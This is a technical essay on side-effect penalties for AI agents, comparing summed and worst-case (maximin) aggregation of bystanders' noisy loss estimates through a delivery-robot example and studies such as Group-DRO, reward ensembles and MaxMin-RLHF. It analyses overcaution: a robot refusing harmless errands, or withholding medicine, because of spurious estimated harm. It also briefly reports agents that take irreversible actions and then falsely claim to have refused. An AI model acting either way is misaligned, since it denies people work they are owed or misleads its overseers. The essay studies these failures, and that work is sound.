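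The robot can reduce fresh errors by averaging its estimates. Using the mean of two mornings' estimates lowers the chance of refusing from 90 to 21 per cent, and using four mornings' estimates lowers it to 0.3 per cent. Averaging does not reduce a persistent error, which is the same every morning. Fresh errors are also easier to notice, because a robot that delivers a parcel on Tuesday and refuses an identical one on Wednesday is obviously unreliable. If the robot always refuses, it may seem to have a reason.

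### Which resident the robot protects

The robot can often adjust an errand instead of refusing it, for example by taking another corridor or going an hour later. Under the maximin penalty, only an adjustment that helps the resident with the largest estimated loss improves the score. When the true losses are equal and the errors are fresh, each of n residents has a 1/n chance of being that person. The chance that a particular resident comes out worst on two days running is 1/n², and there are n residents, so the chance that the same person comes out worst both times is

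n × 1/n² = 1/n

With 100 residents this is 1 per cent. Over 30 days the robot would arrange its errands around roughly 26 different people, though it was harming none of them more than anyone else.

A clear difference in the losses reduces the switching. If one resident loses 3σ and the others nothing, that resident comes out worst on about 68 per cent of days, and on both of two consecutive days about 46 per cent of the time. At 5σ, the two-day figure is about 98 per cent. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) similarly argues that a reinforcement learning agent reliably picks the action with the highest value despite noise only if the values differ enough.

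The action that a learning agent rates best does change this readily. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this happens while a neural network learns to play Atari video games. In a typical run, one update to the network changed the top-rated action in about 10 per cent of all game situations. Over 50 specialists had guessed how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median guess was 1,000. The changes continued after the agents' scores had stopped improving, and they were rarer with a learning method that widens the gaps between action values.

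These choices were between actions rather than people, and they changed in 10 per cent of cases, far less than the 99 per cent that fully independent errors would give. But the same cause could easily affect a side-effect penalty. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how training a network on one batch of situations also changes its outputs for situations outside the batch. A robot that learns something about one resident might also change its estimates for the others.

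A persistent error stops the switching but can keep the robot focused on the wrong person. Suppose a faulty model adds 5σ to one resident's estimated loss every day, while the other errors are drawn anew each day. When the errand harms nobody, that resident has the largest estimated loss on about 99 per cent of days. If a neighbour actually loses 3σ, the neighbour's estimated loss exceeds that resident's on only 8 per cent of days. A model that misses the neighbour's loss completely is just as bad, because the neighbour then has the largest estimated loss no more often than someone who has lost nothing.

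Switching is arguably the fairer of the two failures. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) object to always giving a scarce good to whoever has the highest predicted claim, because predictions are uncertain and a fixed rule repeats its mistakes on the same people. For example, if many employers buy hiring software from one vendor, they may all reject the same applicant. The paper proposes a lottery that gives everyone with a claim some chance, with better chances for stronger claims.

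By that standard, fresh errors at least spread the robot's attention among the residents. After a year of daily errands, about 97 per cent of them would have come out worst in the robot's estimates at least once. But noise is a poor substitute for a lottery, because the robot's attention goes most often to the residents it knows least well rather than to those with the most to lose.

### Lowering the weight

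A designer whose robot refuses nearly every errand will probably reduce the penalty weight. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering it until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is too careless. In their experiments, a weight above 1 always kept the agent from its goal, even without noise. Reaching the goal ended the episode and every auxiliary reward, so the agent's score for succeeding was 1 minus the weight.

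When noise causes the refusals, a lower weight discounts real harm along with the spurious harm. The table shows this for the maximin penalty.

| Weight β | Chance of refusing if nobody is harmed | If one resident loses 3σ | If one resident loses 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | above 99% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 83% | above 99% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 40% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.4 | below 0.01% | 2% | 50% |

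The weight also sets how much harm the robot will accept for a given task reward, even when it knows the harm exactly. At a weight of 0.5, a robot with perfect estimates would impose a loss of up to 4σ on someone to complete an errand worth 2σ. For the robot to refuse the harmless errand only 5 per cent of the time, the weight must be cut much further under the summed penalties, to about 0.12 for the signed sum and 0.04 for the clipped sum. With perfect estimates, those weights would let the robot impose losses of about 16σ and 50σ respectively on one resident.

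Alamdari and colleagues saw none of this when they varied the weight in their workshop simulation, because their agent had the correct value functions. As the weight rose, the second agent's reward stayed the same or increased, and an intermediate weight gave the highest total reward for both agents. In the building, raising the weight of the maximin penalty much above 1 gives nobody more protection from this errand and only keeps the robot in the lobby.

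Finding a good weight by trial is risky. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing and then reducing it gradually. They warn of a "precipitous jump", where a million reductions have no effect and the next could skip the safe range and lead straight to dangerous behaviour. Lindner and colleagues say that any fixed step size may have this problem. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because some effects appear only much later.

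Noise alone can make the range of usable weights narrow. Suppose the designer wants the robot to refuse at most 5 per cent of harmless errands and at least 95 per cent of errands that cause one resident a loss of 5σ. Only weights between about 0.59 and 0.61 satisfy both conditions. A designer who lowers the weight from 1 in steps of 0.25 would skip this range. At 0.75 the robot refuses 32 per cent of harmless errands, and at 0.5 it accepts 16 per cent of the harmful ones. If the loss is 3σ, no weight satisfies both conditions.

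Persistent errors also mean that a weight tuned in one building may be wrong for another. When its errors persist, the robot starts to run the errand once β falls below 2σ divided by its largest error, and that threshold lies between 0.61 and 1.06 in nine buildings out of ten.

A designer could also let the weight adjust itself during use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that raises the weight after each observed harm and lowers it otherwise. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target, but it depends on someone observing the harm.

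### When refusals are worth their cost

A missed delivery can be made the next day, but some damage is permanent. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot with a badly specified reward. Its designers can correct the reward after the first accident, but that will not repair the equipment or heal an injured worker. Naiff and Goel argue that overstating an action's impact is the safer error, because the result is a less capable agent. They also suggest counting an action as impactful if it is impactful to any person, which means taking the maximum over people.

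Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm the refusals prevent. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 1 makes the robot refuse about 86 percentage points more of the harmless errands, and each refusal forfeits 2σ. It also makes the robot refuse 59 points more of the errands that its value functions score as a 3σ loss to one resident. If one errand in 100 is harmful in this way, the higher weight is worthwhile only if the true damage is above roughly 290σ. If one in ten is, the threshold falls to 28σ. A permanent injury that the value functions score as a passing nuisance could easily be that bad.

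The argument is weaker for enormous harms that the robot estimates correctly. A loss of 1,000σ stops the errand whether the weight is 0.1 or 1, so the extra refusals add nothing. The argument is also weaker for harms that do not appear in the estimates. The robot then refuses 90 per cent of dangerous and harmless errands alike, and flipping a weighted coin would work equally well. If the hidden risk does more than 2σ of harm per errand on average, it would be better to stop all the errands, and if it does less, to run them all. Needless refusals are therefore most useful between these two cases, where a serious harm appears in the estimates but looks small.

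### When doing nothing does harm

All of this assumes that staying in the lobby is safe. Lindner and colleagues note that for a car on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline is particularly unsuitable there, because it compares each movement of the wheel with letting go of it. Inaction gets a penalty of zero only because it is the point of comparison. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), research on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance.

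Suppose the parcel contains medicine, and the resident who ordered it will be 10σ worse off without it. The errand is still worth 2σ to the robot and still harms nobody. Compared with doing nothing, the errand gives that resident a gain of 10σ, or a loss of −10σ.

The resident's gain from receiving the medicine hardly changes the maximin penalty, because the penalty depends on the largest estimated loss, and errors for the other 99 residents still push that above 2σ about 90 per cent of the time. The robot therefore leaves the resident without medicine about as often as it would fail to deliver an ordinary parcel, even though the penalty is meant to protect whoever loses most and this resident is the only one with much to lose. Clipping also discards the gain, so the clipped sum still blocks the errand almost every time. The signed sum counts the gain, and its chance of blocking the errand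 falls from 42 to 12 per cent.

Evaluations of AI agents have begun to count both kinds of mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired tasks to measure how often agents built on language models hold back when they should act, and how often they act when they should hold back. It also identifies agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused, so an agent's own statements are a poor guide to its caution. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) studies agents that are allowed to quit a task, and it also scores safety and helpfulness separately.

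A different baseline would help the resident who needs medicine. If the robot compared its options with a world in which the medicine arrives, doing nothing would have an estimated penalty of about 10σ, while the errand would have about 2.5σ of spurious harm, so the robot would practically always go. But someone has to know in advance that the medicine ought to arrive. Lindner and colleagues note that experts can sometimes design a safe baseline policy by hand, though this takes time and is not always feasible. They consider the general problem unsolved for tasks that need continuous control.

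## What experiments with worst-case objectives have found

No published experiment appears to have added noise to bystanders' values in a side-effect penalty and compared the summed version with the maximin version. Alamdari and colleagues gave their agent exact value functions. They suggested checking a finished policy in simulations that vary the environment. Such a check could easily include errors in the value functions, but they report no such check. In 2026 Overman and Bayati extended attainable utility preservation to work with any scoring function, so a designer could now try it with noisy estimates of each bystander's loss. Until someone does, the evidence has to come from other problems with a similar mathematical form.

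*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports the closest test of a noisy safety signal. An agent built on the language model Claude Sonnet acted in five small grid worlds and received warnings of danger, some of them false. In the world designed to test side effects, its score fell from 43 to 35 once the rate of false warnings reached 10 per cent. The agent still avoided most, but not all, of the irreversible box pushes. In two other worlds, false warnings made no difference even at a rate of 50 per cent. In a fourth, the score collapsed at 5 per cent and recovered at higher rates. This may be chance, because each test had only three rounds of three episodes.

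In the box-pushing world, false alarms made the agent slightly less safe, whereas in the parcel example they made the robot refuse. The box-pushing agent had to work out from the warnings which actions were dangerous, and false warnings made that harder. The warnings did not distinguish between bystanders, so the experiment cannot be used to compare the sum with the maximum.

### Training on the group with the highest loss

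A machine-learning model that makes few errors on average may still make many for a small group of people. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group-DRO, is a common remedy. At each training step, the algorithm measures how badly the model fits each group's data, a quantity called the training loss, and adjusts the model to fit the worst group better. If each group stands for a bystander and its training loss for that bystander's estimated loss, Group-DRO minimises a maximin penalty.

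Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested what happens when one group's data are noisy. They simulated three groups with 450, 450 and 100 examples. Each example consisted of two random numbers, and in every group the correct label was 1 if their sum was above zero and 0 otherwise. When they flipped 20 per cent of the first group's training labels, Group-DRO trained only on that group.

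When 20 per cent of a group's labels are wrong, a model does best by giving the correct label a probability of 80 per cent. Its average training loss on that group is then −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. With the same confidence, its training loss on a group with correct labels is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The difference of 0.28 is spurious harm, because the model's rule is equally good for all three groups. Further training cannot remove this difference, so the noisy group keeps the highest loss, as does the resident whose estimated loss a faulty model raises every day.

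Piratla and colleagues compared Group-DRO with their own method, Common Gradient Descent, which favours the group whose data would do most to reduce the average training loss across all groups. On correctly labelled test data, the worst group's loss averaged 0.35 with Group-DRO and 0.25 with Common Gradient Descent. The learned parameters also varied more with Group-DRO, with a variance of 1.88 over six runs, compared with 0.32 for Common Gradient Descent.

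In another of their tests, the labels were correct, but the three groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples, and the correct rule differed slightly between groups. Group-DRO split its training weight equally between the first and last groups, so the two examples in the last group received half of the total. Its worst-group loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for Common Gradient Descent. A robot with a maximin penalty has the same problem with a guest it has seen only once.

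These tests do not compare the maximum with a plain sum. Piratla and colleagues do prove that Common Gradient Descent settles at a point where no small change to the model reduces the average of the groups' losses. But it gets there by choosing which groups to train on, and if no group's data helped any other group, it would choose them as Group-DRO does. The noise test included no model trained on the plain average, so it shows that the maximum can fail but not how well a sum would have done.

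They did include the plain average in their tests on standard datasets. The table shows accuracy for the worst group in five of these.

| Dataset | Task | Plain average | Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in portraits | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| WaterBirds | Land bird or water bird | 61.2% | 85.0% |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | 69.0% | 76.6% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 56.0% | 70.0% |
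| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | 32.3% | 30.8% |

Group-DRO does much better on the first four. In CelebA, for example, the training data include only 1,387 blond men, and a model trained to minimize average loss tends to treat short hair as a sign that someone is not blond. The high loss for blond men therefore reflects a real flaw in the model, and training that concentrates on that loss improves the model.

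Piratla and colleagues say FMoW is different because they expect the accuracy of its human labels to vary by region, which resembles their noise test. They say the same of PovertyMap, a dataset for estimating wealth from satellite images, where Group-DRO also did worse than the plain average. But the differences are small. The two FMoW figures are 1.5 points apart, with standard deviations of 1.2 points for the plain average and 0.8 for Group-DRO, so these datasets are weak evidence that noise caused the failure.

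More recent work has looked for guarantees. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, study a single artificial neuron and allow any kind of error in the labels. Let w* be the parameters that solve the worst-group problem, and let OPT be their loss on the worst group. With high probability, their algorithm finds parameters ŵ for which

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C·OPT + ε

where C is a constant and ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. Wrong labels add to OPT, so one very noisy group weakens the guarantee for every group. And w* is the best solution for the noisy data, which may not be the best one for the people the data describe. The theorem shows that an algorithm can come close to the worst-group solution in spite of noise, but the noise may already have moved that solution.

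### Five estimates of the same reward

In an experiment with language models, by contrast, a worst-case rule was more robust to noise than the mean. Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. If this training goes too far, the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called overoptimisation and is closely related to the optimizer's curse.

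Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure the "true" quality of every answer. They used its judgements to label pairs of answers, reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people, and trained five smaller reward models on the result. They then combined the five predicted rewards in three ways:

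- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five, where λ is a weight

One of their tests used best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a question, here up to 12,500, and the one with the highest combined reward is chosen. With noisy labels, true quality eventually fell as n grew when answers were selected by the mean, but not when they were selected by the minimum or with the variance penalty. With correct labels, it did not fall under any of the three methods. All three, even the mean, did better than a single reward model, improving final quality by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

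When Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead of selecting among its answers, the advantage was smaller. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. To stop it, they had to add a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, and the answers were noticeably worse.

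This is consistent with the result for Group-DRO. The five reward models all estimate one quantity, the quality of a given answer, so if they disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Their disagreement therefore measures uncertainty, and a low combined reward for a disputed answer is a sensible precaution. Estimates for different people, however, can disagree because the people are affected differently. An agent penalized by the maximum over people takes a noisy estimate for one person as fact and then neglects everyone else.

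Even for repeated estimates, the mean can work better than the minimum. If the five predicted rewards for every answer have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the minimum is too low by 1.16σ on average for each answer, which doesn't bias the ranking. But the minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67σ, compared with 0.45σ for the mean, so the mean would select better answers. The minimum probably did better in the experiment because some answers had unusually large errors, for example when one reward model gave a bad answer far too high a reward.

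Measurements from the reinforcement learning runs support this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the language model optimised their mean, but by only about 20 per cent with the variance penalty. So optimising the mean led the language model towards answers the reward models disagreed on. Similarly, in the earlier calculation for ten harmless actions, the summed penalty favoured the noisier actions, while the maximin penalty avoided them.

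A robot could have five independent estimates of the loss for each of 100 unharmed residents. If it averages the five for each resident and then takes the largest average, the spurious harm is 2.51σ/√5, or 1.12σ. If it takes the largest of all 500 estimates, the spurious harm is 3.04σ. Combining pessimism about each person's estimates with a maximum over people increases the spurious harm, so a designer who wants both should expect many more refusals.

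The five reward models were also less independent than the calculation assumes, because they learned from identical data and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples. If all five learn the same mistake from the wrong labels, the minimum is wrong too. Coste and colleagues say the minimum works as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the answer.

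They tested only one level of noise, with language models of 1.4 billion parameters, and called for replication with larger ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses noise levels of 10, 20 and 30 per cent to measure how quickly each method gets worse. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) builds caution about noisy preferences into training. In one example, a language model trained on noisy comparisons wrote reward functions, and the cautious method led it to define what to reward more narrowly than the standard method did.

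### Choosing how many estimates to take the minimum over

A method from 2020 gives the designer control over how pessimistic a minimum is. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate, because it takes the highest of several noisy values. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, keep N estimates of each action's value. They take the lowest of the N for each action, and then the highest of these across actions. The new target for an estimate is

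r + γ·maxₐ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. With N = 1, this is ordinary Q-learning.

They calculate the bias for M actions with equal true values and independent errors distributed uniformly between −τ and τ. The bias can be derived in four steps.

1. Write each error as τ − 2τU, where U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A low error then corresponds to a high U.
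2. The lowest of an action's N errors corresponds to the highest of N values of U. This is below u with probability u^N.
3. The best-looking action has the smallest of M such values. This is above u with probability (1 − u^N)^M.
4. The average of this smallest value is the integral of (1 − u^N)^M from 0 to 1. Call it t. The bias is then γτ(1 − 2t).

The integral equals the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k from 1 to M. The table gives the resulting bias for γ = 1.

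| Number of estimates (N) | 2 actions | 8 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33τ | 0.78τ | 0.98τ |
| 2 | −0.07τ | 0.40τ | 0.82τ |
| 4 | −0.42τ | −0.06τ | 0.43τ |
| 8 | −0.67τ | −0.44τ | −0.06τ |

The bias grows with the number of actions and shrinks with the number of estimates. Four estimates nearly cancel it when there are 8 actions, but about eight are needed when there are 100.

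An agent that picks the action with the lowest maximin penalty performs the same two operations, with bystanders in place of repeated estimates. For 10 bystanders, the earlier calculation put the crossover between overstated and understated harm at 710 harmless actions. With N = 10 and M = 710, the formula here gives a bias of only 0.01τ, although the errors have a different distribution. A designer can choose N in Maxmin Q-learning, but the number of bystanders depends on who is in the building, and leaving some of them out of the penalty to correct the bias would leave them unprotected.

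Extra estimates also have a drawback if they have to share the same data, because each of the N estimates then uses only 1/N of the observations and τ grows in proportion to √N. Lan and colleagues calculate that the minimum of these estimates varies less than a single estimate based on all the data only when N is at least 8.

In a small simulation, overestimating and underestimating rewards each helped in some conditions. The agent could stop with a reward of 0 or go on to a state with eight actions, each with a very noisy reward. When those rewards averaged slightly above zero, ordinary Q-learning found the right choice fastest, while Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, settled on a worse policy. When the rewards averaged slightly below zero, every method found the right choice, and Double Q-learning was fastest. Pessimism about noisy options, such as that of a maximin penalty,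 therefore helps when those options are bad but leads to worse choices when they are good.

They also tested noisy rewards in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill in as few steps as possible. The reward for each step was −1 on average, with normally distributed noise added. With little noise, all the methods did about equally well. As the noise grew, Maxmin Q-learning remained much more stable than ordinary Q-learning, Double Q-learning or Averaged Q-learning, which uses the mean of several estimates. At the highest noise level, ordinary and Averaged Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. As in the study by Coste and colleagues, taking the minimum worked better under noise than taking the mean, and again all the estimates were of the same quantity.

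### The least satisfied group of users

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a worst-case objective across groups of people. Ordinary RLHF trains a single reward model on everyone's comparisons, so a majority's preferences can outweigh a minority's. In one test, where the majority had ten times as many users as the minority, the single reward model predicted the majority's preferences correctly 72 per cent of the time and the minority's 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

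MaxMin-RLHF uses a separate reward model for each group. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version. This is the Group-DRO procedure with rewards in place of training losses.

The algorithm is not told who belongs to which group, so it has to estimate the groups and their rewards together. It starts with one reward model per group and repeats two steps:

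1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the users assigned to it.

In the larger experiments, the researchers set the number of groups to two and used 60 training users, 30 from each group. GPT-4 simulated the users from written descriptions of each group's preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted every user into the correct group in all three datasets.

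They then trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original version's. The table shows how often the trained model won according to each group's preferences. In the last row, group A is the majority.

| Training | Dataset 1, A / B | Dataset 2, A / B | Dataset 3, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
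| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with the 10-to-1 model, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points without lowering the majority's. But MaxMin-RLHF learned from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher in all six comparisons with that row, by 0.8 to 8 points. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points.

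The experiment also changed two things at once. MaxMin-RLHF uses a separate reward model for each group and trains on the minimum of their rewards, while the comparison models do neither. A language model trained on the mean of the two groups' separate rewards would have shown how much of the gain comes from the minimum. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This experiment also lacked a comparison with the mean of separate rewards.

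Comparing reward levels between groups raises a further difficulty. If a group's reward model gives two answers rewards r₁ and r₂, it predicts that the group prefers the first with probability

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Adding 10 to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, so the users' choices cannot show which version is right. But the addition can change which group has the lowest reward, and so which group the training favours. The minimum therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant unless the designer first gives the groups a common zero point. A penalty on losses is less affected, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

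Chakraborty and colleagues did not add noise to the users' feedback in these experiments. Suppose 20 per cent of one group's choices were recorded wrongly. Even if everyone in the group preferred the first answer, only 80 per cent of the recorded choices would favour it, and the estimated difference in reward could not exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the groups' rewards were measured from a common zero point, the noisy group's estimated reward could stay the lowest however good the answers became for its members. Training would then keep favouring that group, as Group-DRO did with the mislabelled examples.

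## Correcting the estimates before they are aggregated

A maximin penalty treats every estimate as equally reliable, so a group with wrong labels, or a guest the robot has seen only once, can dominate it. A designer can correct each estimate for its noise before adding up the losses or taking the largest. The best-known correction is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the value the designer would have expected without the data, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly.

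### Shrinking each loss towards a prior

Suppose the designer expects losses to be normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation ω before the robot has observed anyone. This expectation is called the prior. The robot then makes an estimate X whose error has standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule combines the two into a new expected loss, the posterior mean:

posterior mean = w·X + (1 − w)·m, with w = ω² / (ω² + σ²)

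Here are two bystanders, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1:

| Bystander | Estimated loss | Error (σ) | Weight (w) | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Guest | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With the raw estimates, the maximin penalty is 4 and the robot tries to protect the guest. After shrinkage, the penalty is 1.6 and the robot tries to protect the resident. If the prior is right, protecting the resident is the better choice, although the guest still has a 21 per cent chance of losing more than the resident.

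Shrinkage understates real harm when that harm is unusual. If the guest's loss really is 4, the posterior mean averages 0.8, which leaves out 80 per cent of the loss. Under the prior, about one person in 30,000 has a loss of 4 or more, and the formula treats such an estimate as mostly noise. More observations of the guest reduce the shrinkage. If the estimate stays at 4, the guest's posterior mean overtakes the resident's at the third observation and reaches 3.2 after 16.

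Smith and Winkler proposed this formula as a remedy for the optimizer's curse, and titotal tested it in the simulation of 30 charitable projects described earlier. Titotal gave the well-understood projects a weight of 0.8 and the uncertain ones 0.2. Picking the project with the highest corrected estimate saved more lives than any of the simpler strategies. It led to a well-understood project 90 per cent of the time, and to the right kind of project in about 75 per cent of runs, up from 30 per cent before the correction.

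All of this improvement came from the difference in reliability. As titotal notes, shrinkage does not reorder estimates that are equally uncertain. For a side-effect penalty with equal errors and a prior mean of zero, shrinkage multiplies every estimate by the same w, which is equivalent to multiplying the penalty weight β by w. In the parcel example, a prior with ω = σ halves every estimate, so a robot with the maximin penalty behaves as it did at a weight of 0.5. It almost never refuses the harmless errand, but it accepts 16 per cent of the errands that harm one resident by 5σ.

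### Two meanings of the worst loss

When the robot chooses an action, it has the estimates but not the true losses. It therefore needs posterior means, which are correct on average over all the true losses that could lie behind a given estimate. Unbiased estimates are correct on average only over the errors that could occur for a given true loss. A comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler making this point. Choosing the lowest estimate does not bias posterior means, because they already take all the estimates into account.

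This works for the summed penalty because the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses. Suppose the robot chooses among ten actions that affect 100 bystanders, and the true losses and the errors are all independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the ten raw totals averages −21.8, an apparent gain, but the true total for the chosen action averages only −10.9. Shrinkage removes this optimizer's curse, because the robot's estimate for the chosen action then also averages −10.9.

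The maximum has no such property. For one action and 100 bystanders under the same assumptions, the largest raw estimate averages 3.55, the largest true loss 2.51, and the largest posterior mean 1.77. Shrinkage therefore replaces an average overstatement of 1.04 with an average understatement of 0.74.

The figure of 1.77 is still the right answer to one question. It is the average true loss of the person who appears to lose most. But someone else often loses more, and the robot does not know who. A designer therefore has to choose between two targets:

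- the largest expected loss, which is the highest posterior mean
- the expected largest loss, which is the average of the largest true loss, whoever suffers it

The largest expected loss can be much smaller than the expected largest loss. Suppose the robot's cooking will take 100 points from exactly one of 100 students, and each student is equally likely to be the one affected. Each student's expected loss is 1 point, so the largest expected loss is 1, while the expected largest loss is 100. The worst-off rule of Alamdari and colleagues compares people's expected values, so it resembles using the largest expected loss.

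The next table shows how the two targets depend on data quality, again for 100 bystanders and a prior standard deviation of 1. The last column is the average of the second target.

| Error (σ) | Largest raw estimate | Largest posterior mean | Largest true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| No observations | – | 0 | 2.51 |

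A penalty based on the largest posterior mean is lowest for the actions the robot knows least about. If five of ten actions have errors of 0.5 and the other five have errors of 2, the robot almost always picks an action with the larger error, although neither group is more harmful on average. With raw estimates, the maximin penalty steered the robot away from unfamiliar actions. Shrinkage steers it toward them, which may be more dangerous in a kitchen full of chemicals.

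Using the expected largest loss as the penalty avoids this. The robot can calculate it by simulation. In each draw, it samples a possible loss for every bystander from that person's posterior distribution and records the largest, then it averages these largest losses over many draws. For the resident and the guest above, this gives 1.72, slightly more than the largest posterior mean of 1.6. If the prior and the error model are correct, the robot can also choose the action with the lowest penalty without being subject to the optimizer's curse, because the average already takes all the estimates into account.

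### Whether anyone can know the prior

These results assume that the designer knows the true spread of the losses. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic, because in many situations it is very hard to defend any particular prior. Its example is a programme to treat people for light worm infections. The case for the programme extrapolates from a study in a place with much heavier infections, and the analyst doubts that anyone can choose the necessary discounts reliably.

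The resident and guest example is sensitive in this way. The guest has the smaller posterior mean only if ω is below 1.87. If the designer thinks losses typically vary by 2 points instead of 1, the posterior means are 1.9 for the resident and 2.0 for the guest, and the robot protects the guest again. Raising the prior mean from 0 to anything above 1.33 has the same effect.

A commenter replied to the analyst that any particular prior is as hard to attack as to defend. Refusing to choose a prior doesn't avoid the problem. Since w approaches 1 as ω grows, using the raw estimates amounts to assuming that a loss of a million points is as likely as a loss of one, which is harder to defend than most priors.

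The analyst suggested favouring options that look good under several models and distrusting those that look good under only one. The commenter objected that this has its own version of the curse. If the robot keeps whichever action looks harmless under the most models, that action will tend to look harmless under some of them by luck. The suggestion still has some value for a side-effect penalty, since a designer can run the robot with several priors and see whether its choices change.

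With enough bystanders, a designer who knows σ can estimate the prior variance ω² from the estimates themselves. Their variance is ω² + σ² on average, so subtracting σ² gives an estimate of ω². If 100 estimates have a variance of 2 and σ is 1, then ω² is about 1, with a standard error of 0.28, and the weight w is probably between about 0.4 and 0.6. With three students, the standard error would be as large as the variance of the estimates. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* notes that statisticians call models of this kind hierarchical or multilevel.

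This approach still requires the designer to know σ. titotal adds that if the estimates share errors, a correction that treats them as independent will be too strong. Some estimates may also have been corrected already. GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from a single experiment, and titotal thinks a second correction for the optimizer's curse would count the same doubt twice. An error common to all the bystanders also moves their average, so shrinking the estimates towards that average does not remove any of it.

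The shape of the prior matters most for rare, severe harms. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks an estimate of 6 with an error of 1 to a posterior mean of 3. If the designer instead allows for one person in 100 to be unusually vulnerable, with losses that have a standard deviation of 5, the same estimate shrinks only to 5.5, while an estimate of 2 still shrinks to 1.0. A prior like this protects an allergic student much better, but only if someone considered allergies when choosing it.

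### Splitting the observations

Sample splitting, introduced earlier, needs no prior. It uses half of the observations to identify the person with the largest estimated loss and the other half to measure that person's loss.

The split-sample estimate uses half the data to pick the bystander who seems to lose most, and the other half to measure that person's loss. If the action harms nobody, the estimate averages exactly zero, however many bystanders there are, whereas the ordinary maximum does worst in this case. But the errors in each half are larger by a factor of √2, so the robot picks the wrong person more often. Suppose one of 100 bystanders loses 3σ and the others lose nothing, where σ is the error with all the data. The robot picks the right person only 36 per cent of the time. Otherwise it measures a loss of zero on average, so the split-sample estimate averages 1.1σ. The ordinary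 maximum averages 3.2σ, which is far closer to the true loss.

van Hasselt proved that the bias of split samples can exceed the bias they are meant to prevent, and his paper discusses an example from machine learning. Two other researchers had tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where its true error rate was 50 per cent. The best measured error rate was 41.7 per cent, which was too optimistic, and a cross-validated estimate was 54.2 per cent, which was too pessimistic. They thought the second error arose because cross-validation had removed an example from each training set. van Hasselt attributes it to the downward bias of cross-validation itself, which applies to the estimated performance.

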